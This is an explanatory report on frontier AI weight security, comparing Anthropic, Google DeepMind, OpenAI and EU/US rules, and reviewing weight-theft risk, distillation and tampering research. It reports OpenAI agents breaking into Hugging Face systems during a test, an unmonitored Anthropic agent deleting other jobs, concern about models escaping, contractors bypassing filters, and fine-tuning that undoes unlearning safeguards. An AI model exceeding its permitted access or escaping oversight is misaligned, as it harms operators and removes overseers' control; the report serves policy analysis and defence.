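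In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the isolated-network project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, measured some of the cost to productivity and listed the controls it would need. It had done little on the corresponding physical security, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype for checking outputs worked on live systems and had caught one harmless fault. This is progress on security against states, but most of it is still research into what such security would require.

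### The threshold met in November 2026

Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November 2026, when the automated-research threshold became relevant in practice. A developer can meet the threshold with models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress. For example, if progress were a 9-fold gain a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain a year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

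On 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of its policy, which probably refers to the same decision.

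The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluation group METR, which saw the unredacted data, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

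Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic had promised to define that standard before training or deploying any model that reached it. Under version 3.4, once the threshold is met, Anthropic follows its own plan of research projects, monitoring and published risk reports, while SL4 remains a recommendation. The target date for the main security goal is more than seven months after the announcement.

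Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, meant to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### The dispute over version 3

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credited the company with announcing the change openly, but argued that it would make future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. If the developer best known for such commitments drops them, others have less reason to make or believe them. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance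 has largely failed if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations even while it leads the field.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, responded to the main criticism on the day of the release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as binding. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

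The footnote in version 2.2 partly supports Karnofsky, because anyone who read it knew that the promise was conditional. But the footnote applied only if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic could lower its requirements. Version 3.0 removed the general condition in advance, before Anthropic thought competition had forced the choice.

The argument returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among several reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, including delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering biology questions. Another example came on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’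 on AI*, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said the delay would be longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. So Anthropic still slows down for security, but it decides when to do so and how much security is enough.

Critics can also argue that Anthropic tends to adjust its thresholds as its models approach them. In 2024, it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not require ASL-3, and downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint. It narrowed its rule on insiders in the month it first applied ASL-3. In April 2026, it specified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double. In July, it excluded cases in which AI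 greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. That revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic published a reason for each change, and some are persuasive. Doubling productivity is different from doubling progress, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need correction. Anthropic later announced that it had met the revised threshold, based on forecasts that outsiders could not have checked, so it seems unlikely that it simply wanted to avoid the threshold. But Anthropic writes the thresholds, judges whether it has met them and bears the consequences if it has. Small changes of definition can decide the outcome when the estimate is 1.97 and the limit is 2.

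A more technical objection is that SL4 is too weak for AI that automates research. Such a model would be among the most valuable things a rival state could steal, so the state would be likely to use one of its few top-priority operations on it, and SL4 is not meant to stop those. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected that this threshold might need more than ASL-4, and the SL5 Task Force's draft is aimed at the same stage. Anthropic's reply can only be inferred from its policy. It recommends SL4 only roughly, ties the level to the strongest attackers outside a safety regime, and is paying for research into stronger protection because it does not yet know how to provide it. Those points answer the charge that Anthropic has overlooked top-priority attacks by states, but the weights of its most capable models remain exposed to them in the meantime.

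## How do other developers and governments make the link?

Anthropic's recommendations don't bind other developers, who have made their own choices about how much security a dangerous model needs. Most of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* use capability thresholds. Google DeepMind attaches a RAND security level to each of its main thresholds, while OpenAI attaches a list of security practices instead of a level. The laws in Europe and the United States start from the computing power used to train a model and let the developer decide which attackers to stop.

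### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has five main thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels.

Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for three of its thresholds. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The second is the equivalent for high-impact cyberattacks. The third, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. For two other thresholds, which are about AI research, it recommends Security Level 3 once a model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and Security Level 4 once a model can do all the work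 of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Level 2+, which is not on RAND's scale, starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, teams that look for disloyal staff and mock attacks that imitate strong hacking groups. RAND's SL3 is aimed at much the same people, so 2+ is meant to stop them with fewer measures. At SL3, Google DeepMind would add protection against an employee acting alone, hardened infrastructure and more barriers to copying data out.

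Google DeepMind goes no higher than level 2+ for weapons because the people whom such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it, being less capable than OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates. This resembles Anthropic's reason for leaving states out of ASL-3, and it has a similar weakness, since the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to the people the threshold is about. The extra measures in 2+ offer some protection against that, although Google DeepMind does not mention this risk in its stated reason.

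For hacking, Google DeepMind concedes that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only 2+, which it does not expect to keep a state out, because defenders can automate their work too, society can adapt after a theft, and stronger security would slow innovation. This trade-off looks reasonable if defenders have a comparable model and time to use it, but much less so if the theft goes unnoticed and the thief finds the flaws first.

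Google DeepMind is more lenient on research than Anthropic, which also recommends roughly SL4 for a dramatic speed-up. Google DeepMind expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. However, someone with enough computing power and a model that could fully automate research might quickly reach abilities far beyond those in the other thresholds, and Google DeepMind accepts that security at that stage may have substantial costs.

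It is less clear how firmly these levels bind Google DeepMind. The company adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures. It can also continue developing or releasing a model without the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds. One possible ground is that its protection matches what other developers give similar models. Another is that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer relied on the first ground, each could justify a low standard by citing the others' low standards.

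Google DeepMind says in its defence that these levels are of limited use unless the whole field applies them, because a thief can target the developer with the weakest security. That is right when several companies have similar models. But the first company to reach a threshold has the only model worth stealing, so while its lead lasts, the risk of theft depends on its own security. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed Level 2+ but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

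### OpenAI's controls and the undefined Critical standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the Critical threshold if it helps an expert develop a new one as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

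A model with a High capability needs security controls while it is still in development. OpenAI must build several layers of defence, give staff only the access their jobs require, vet its suppliers, watch its systems around the clock and have outsiders audit them. For self-improvement, the High threshold requires only these controls.

OpenAI aligns its controls with general information security standards, such as ISO 27001 and the US government's catalogue of controls. It does not name a RAND level, and describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". An auditor could therefore confirm that the controls exist, but not that they meet OpenAI's goal, because the company has not said whether it wants to stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence service.

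The Critical threshold has a stricter rule, under which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. On paper this is the toughest consequence in any of the rules compared here, because the default is to stop. Its effect in practice depends on what OpenAI accepts as a specification, a question that came up in August 2026.

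OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI began to introduce stronger encryption and protection for the weights, along with isolated test environments, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Some training had already stopped for two weeks because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting service, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, and that the company would revise the framework.

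The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical, the first to receive that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale on 3 September.

OpenAI slowed development at considerable cost but never fully halted it. The August and September posts list measures but set no standard for weight security that an outsider could compare with SL3 or SL4. *Path to Astra* considers two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It does not treat theft of the weights as a separate route. Some of the new measures would still hinder a thief. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Most of the other measures are meant to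 contain the model or stop its users from misusing it.

Google DeepMind would have recommended Level 2+ for the same model, because its framework has no second threshold for hacking. So neither company has published a commitment to protect such a model against a state that targets it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance expected this threshold to cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, many of them far from the most capable.

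The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Computing power determines which companies have a security duty, but capability affects how much security they need. Each signatory must write a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. In setting this goal, the company must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

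The goal has to cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name states among these actors, so a company has to decide whether it expects a state to attack. The developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that no state is interested.

The Code also has an appendix of security measures. A company may replace any of them with another that serves the same purpose, and may introduce them in stages as its models improve. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the measures on insiders: background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise insider threats, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, and checks for tampering with training data. The Code calls for regular security reviews by independent outsiders.

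The Code does not require any RAND level, but before a company puts a model on the market, it must tell the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the Security Goal and how far they follow recognised guidance. The Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of this guidance. A company that has prepared only for attacks by criminals would have to say so in its report, and the AI Office could question it.

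A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A company's older models can therefore become exempt as open models improve. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at, say, virology.

If a company finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must fix the problem before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. That can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The company decides for itself whether the risk is unacceptable but has to justify its decision to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is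 higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might also become dangerous and need further laws.

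According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law does not specify a level of security or a class of attacker. Developers must also describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but they choose these themselves, and the law does not require them to strengthen weight security when a model crosses one.

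Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which also gives it a reason to promise little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers can redact parts of the framework to protect their cybersecurity, so outsiders may not see everything a developer has promised.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, is an example of what such rules produce. It sorts hacking and weapons abilities into three tiers each. Its security chapter describes encrypted weights, multi-person approval for access, staff screening and restricted outgoing connections, but does not say that any of these measures vary by tier. It specifies no RAND level, and it has a category for insiders but none for outside attackers. For the EU, this document is only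 a public summary, so the fuller papers sent to the AI Office may be more specific.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2025, required more than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, praised it for requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and for barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a duty, a developer could publish a plan, follow it fully and still break the law because the plan was too weak. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that bring it closer to California's approach, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's version is therefore more useful as an example of a general duty than as a guide to what New York will enforce.

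### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Required security | Attackers covered | If unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: weapons, hacking, manipulation | Measured capability | Level 2+ | Insiders; well-resourced non-state groups | No further development or release, unless the company judges its security adequate anyway |
| Google DeepMind: faster AI research | Measured effect on AI progress | SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Same |
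| Google DeepMind: automated AI research | Measured capability | SL4 | Most ordinary state operations | Same |
| OpenAI: High | Measured capability | Listed controls | "External and internal", no class | No release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Measured capability | Left for OpenAI to specify | Not stated | Halt development |
| EU Code | Training compute; strength varies with capability | Measures that meet the company's own Security Goal | Non-state outsiders; insiders; others the company expects | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model; possible fines |
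| SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Whatever practices the developer publishes | "Internal or external parties" | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Training compute and cost | Reasonable protections | No defined class | Legal action by the state |

Triggers based on computing power and triggers based on measured capability have different weaknesses. A company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and that figure doesn't depend on how good its tests are. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one. Measured capability is much more closely tied to the danger, but tests can miss an ability. The EU Code uses computing power to decide whom to regulate and capability to decide how strictly, so it relies less on computing power as a measure of danger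 but is still exposed to gaps in testing.

### A named level or a general duty?

A named security level gives outsiders something to check. If a company claims SL3 but lets staff keep weights on their laptops, anyone who learns of the laptops can tell that the claim is false. Named levels also make companies easier to compare. For example, Google DeepMind recommends SL3 where Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, but the published texts don't make clear whether OpenAI's controls for a High capability are stronger or weaker than Level 2+.

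Lists of security measures become outdated as attackers get better tools. A duty to provide adequate or reasonable security requires more as attacks improve, without anyone having to amend it. It can also suit companies with very different computer systems, where a single list might require unnecessary work at one company and leave gaps at another.

However, the company is the first to decide what security is adequate, and it pays for that security but does not bear most of the harm from a theft. A regulator or court may disagree later, but perhaps only after the weights have been stolen. The prospect of a later penalty can be enough to make companies careful about ordinary accidents. It works less well for espionage, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that never discovers the theft won't have to defend its precautions.

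Named levels also have a political weakness, because a company that cannot reach one has to admit it or rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A general duty seldom causes that embarrassment. The public learned something from Anthropic's retreat, which is an argument for named levels, but the risk of embarrassment helps to explain why developers avoid them or add exceptions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government agencies to write and update the standards. The group objects that SB 53 provides only for an annual report on whether the law is out of date. Agencies with that power could draw on what the best companies already do and require the others to do the same. They would need enough security expertise to keep up, and a two-year formal process would be slow for this industry.

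The EU Code requires a company to state which attackers it aims to stop, but lets it choose the security measures. This approach is more durable than a list of required measures, and compliance is easier to judge than under a standard of "adequate" security. But because the company also chooses the attackers, it could set a modest goal, meet it and still lose a dangerous model to a state it never planned to stop. To prevent that, a regulator would have to specify which attackers a model with a given capability must be protected from, and neither the EU Code nor the two American laws does so.

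## Could a state steal a leading model's weights today?

A state could probably steal a leading model's weights today if it made the theft a priority. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could stop the most capable state attackers, and security ratings that leaked in December suggest the same. Nobody has shown publicly that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, but a successful theft might well stay secret.

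### The ratings reported in December

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its two sources for the rating were anonymous, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Free Press Journal (2026) also quotes her as saying that this level is well below what is needed to protect against a state like China.

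A company at SL3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. A company just below it might not, and neither is prepared for even the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence service. A leading state can run enough of these operations each year to target several AI companies without using any of its few top-priority operations. Nobody certifies the levels, so "just below SL3" is an assessor's judgement. Another assessor might place the companies a little higher, but that would hardly change how vulnerable they are to states.

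Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by Protothema, a Greek news site. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, and called it a national security matter on which companies and governments have to work together. According to ynet, an Israeli news site, an Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to the delay of at least six weeks to the company's next training run. Anthropic had also moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers.

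Six weeks is enough to fix known flaws, but RAND allows six to twelve months for introducing its SL3 controls, and SL5 would take longer still. Rosen said better protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. All of this would slow research. She also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

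Neuberger and the companies may both be right, but about different security levels. RAND has published the controls for SL3, and a company can adopt them on its own. Government help matters more at the highest levels, where the obstacles include vetting staff and knowing what foreign intelligence services can do.

### Attackers outside the scope of ASL-3

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is firmer evidence than an anonymous rating, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, summarises its appendix on weight security. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws.

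Anthropic drew this boundary in May 2025, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4. It left states out because it did not expect the model to help them much. By July 2026 it had Mythos 5, which it kept from general release because of its hacking ability, and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. State hackers have an obvious use for both. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that Anthropic still protects it only to ASL-3.

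Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. A thief could therefore get a model that Anthropic had tested less thoroughly than the weaker ones it sells.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect against theft. It is adding computing power from several providers with uneven security, which creates more places to attack. Attackers can also use AI models, which are improving faster than defences. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes hacking operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used the company's smaller models to work faster and with fewer resources. According to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the company warned that hackers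 working alone can now mount attacks that used to require a state-backed group.

The remaining reason is a side effect of better safeguards. Anthropic is checking customers' identities more closely, keeping more records of what they do and making it harder to copy a model by studying its answers. Each step makes it harder to use a model without safeguards through the company's service, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. If that is right, a developer that strengthens its safeguards but not its weight security may push its most capable opponents towards stealing the weights.

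The appendix lists ten notable controls. Several were already part of the work for Opus 4, such as hardware keys, approval by a second person and a limit on how fast data can leave. Others restrict where cloud storage can be, make privileged users log in again every hour, and reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved places. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell from the list how well the controls work.

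### The hardening work

Most of Anthropic's recent security work began before the August report. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's security team had concluded by early April that exposure was growing faster than defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also running autonomous AI agents on a scale that access controls and monitoring were not built for, and the company kept adding new infrastructure.

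Anthropic therefore put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier jobs, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old configurations.

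The company also had to consider newer threats than ordinary theft. Its own models might break out of its systems, or outsiders might use AI models to break in. Blocking outgoing traffic helps against both escape and theft, because a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere has to get the same large files past the same barriers as a thief.

OpenAI started tightening its security earlier. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a policy of "information tenting", according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept much of its technology on offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked internet connections without specific approval. These efforts sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek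 released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building it partly from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

These changes are substantial, and many match what RAND recommends at SL3. But the December rating became public eight months after Anthropic's push began and more than two years after OpenAI introduced tenting. Unless the assessments were badly out of date, these changes had brought the companies roughly to the level meant to stop criminals.

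### Do a cloud provider's employees count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models largely on machines that belong to cloud companies, some of which build competing models. This led to an online dispute over whether Anthropic had met its own ASL-3 standard, which is supposed to cover corporate spies. Version 2.2 of its policy excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats the standard must cover, and defines them by their access to systems that process the weights. A critic asked whether this exclusion applies to the staff and executives of the cloud companies.

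The critic argued that if they count as insiders, Anthropic has excluded hundreds of people who do not work for it and whose interests may conflict with its own, which few readers of the policy would have guessed. Otherwise, they are potential corporate spies, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them even though they control the machines.

Anthropic's side replied that its partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to the weights. The critic considered this irrelevant, because the definition depends on who can reach the machines, physically or remotely, whether or not they are authorised to access the weights. The policy can also be read as using "insiders" to mean only Anthropic's own staff. On that reading, data-centre workers are suppliers, whom the company covers through security reviews and agreements with its partners.

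The supplier reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, but it makes Anthropic's claim harder to defend, because ASL-3 then has to stop the cloud companies' employees too. Outsiders don't know how many of those employees could reach the weights or what would happen if one tried, so they can't tell whether Anthropic met the standard.

An intelligence service can recruit either a data-centre technician or an Anthropic engineer, so the definition hardly matters for theft by a state. The technical remedy would be confidential computing, which is designed to protect data even from the machine's owner, but in February 2026 Anthropic listed it only as a possible research project.

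### No confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing a leading model's weights. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report a year later contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked AI companies for data on the subject, which suggests that Congress knew little more than the public.

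This record is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A state that has copied a model's weights gains from keeping quiet, because the company would close the route it used if it learned of the theft. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to tell its customers and investors. RAND's experts reported that such secrecy is normal for state attacks in general.

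The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model's weights, unless such thefts usually become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance of a theft at 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the public would have heard of such a theft by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 26%. If there is an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 8%. Most of the disagreement about whether a theft has happened is therefore about how often such thefts become public.

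Anthropic's own incidents suggest that detection is unreliable. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not record this employee's AI use, and nobody was monitoring the further agents that the first one started. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, the company found out because of the deletion. A careful spy would not delete anything, so would not be discovered this way. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

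On the other hand, Chinese AI companies have gone to great trouble to collect answers from Anthropic's models, which would make less sense if they already had the weights. But this is much weaker evidence about what a state has, because an intelligence service might not share stolen weights with commercial developers, for fear of revealing that it had them.

### Failures short of weight theft

Security can also fail at lower levels of access. Anthropic disclosed two such failures in the August report, both on the platforms that outside workers use to rate and test its models.

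In April 2026, after a tip from outside the company, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used it to reach models unrelated to their work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web reports that nobody took weights or customer data.

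The contractors' access was between ordinary and safeguard-free, because the filters were off but the model presumably still had its training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that a weapons project was unlikely, and worries more that someone could have used the key to collect training data for a rival model.

The second failure was much larger. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed a model with filters against biological weapons, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, often without any screening that could have stopped even a would-be attacker with few resources. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its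 models at one of these firms.

A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the others came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse.

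Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take weeks of sustained help. That is reasonable, but someone could spread a project over many short conversations, and the figures average more than 2,600 exchanges per person. The review also depends on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology.

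Anthropic believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind it does not know about. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low but not negligible. The company has since raised that rating to low, because the February assessment had not considered these platforms. For eleven months, a risk assessment that assumed users faced the filters was wrong about some 50,000 of them.

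The most common way to take something valuable from a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and requires no break-in. Anthropic calls it an attack when someone gets around controls such as regional restrictions to collect outputs systematically and without permission, in order to train a separate model. According to an essay on longform.social, Anthropic earlier attributed more than 16 million interactions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September 2026, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of a far larger effort to improve that company's Qwen models. Qubit reports 151 million interactions between May and July.

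These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The number of interactions also does not show how much a rival learned. Anthropic defines a successful attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the rival model's performance at coding, hacking or biology tasks. The Alibaba figure is far above the transcript threshold, even if an interaction is only a small part of a transcript, but it does not establish that the rival model improved.

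Anthropic tries to make its models' outputs less useful for training other models. It shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also rewrites the notes the main model writes between the steps of a task. To test these measures, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models learned clearly less about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

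A rival with only black-box access to a company's model can use distillation to train a copy whose weights it holds. The copy usually falls short of the original, but the rival can run it without limit, fine-tune it and leave out the original's safeguards. A limit on outgoing data that would make stealing the original's weights take months does little to prevent distillation, because the rival needs only the answers that the company sells.

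## How much more can someone with the weights get out of a model?

When a model refuses a task or does it badly, a customer has to find better wording, but someone with the weights can change the model itself. In experiments that compare the two approaches, changing the model is cheap and works far better when training has suppressed an ability. Otherwise, the extra gain has been small, though few people have published attempts to find it. Most of these experiments use small open models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't freely retrain the leading closed ones.

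### Prompting against tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, lose knowledge of biology that could help with weapons. Researchers call this unlearning. They saved the model at eight stages of each method, which gave them 64 versions, and added one that another team had published.

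They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five searched for text to put in the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations (the numbers that pass through the network), deleting some of its weights, or fine-tuning it. The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for four of the eight unlearning methods, using the version of each that best combined forgetting the biology with keeping other abilities.

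| Model | No attack | Best of five prompt methods | Best of six tampering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting recovered between 1 and 14 points across the eight methods, while tampering recovered 31 to 47 points on seven of them. The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but the TAR model often struggled to write fluently, so there was less worth recovering. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt method.

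Every fine-tuning run was also very short, using at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Tampering used less computing power than the best prompt searches.

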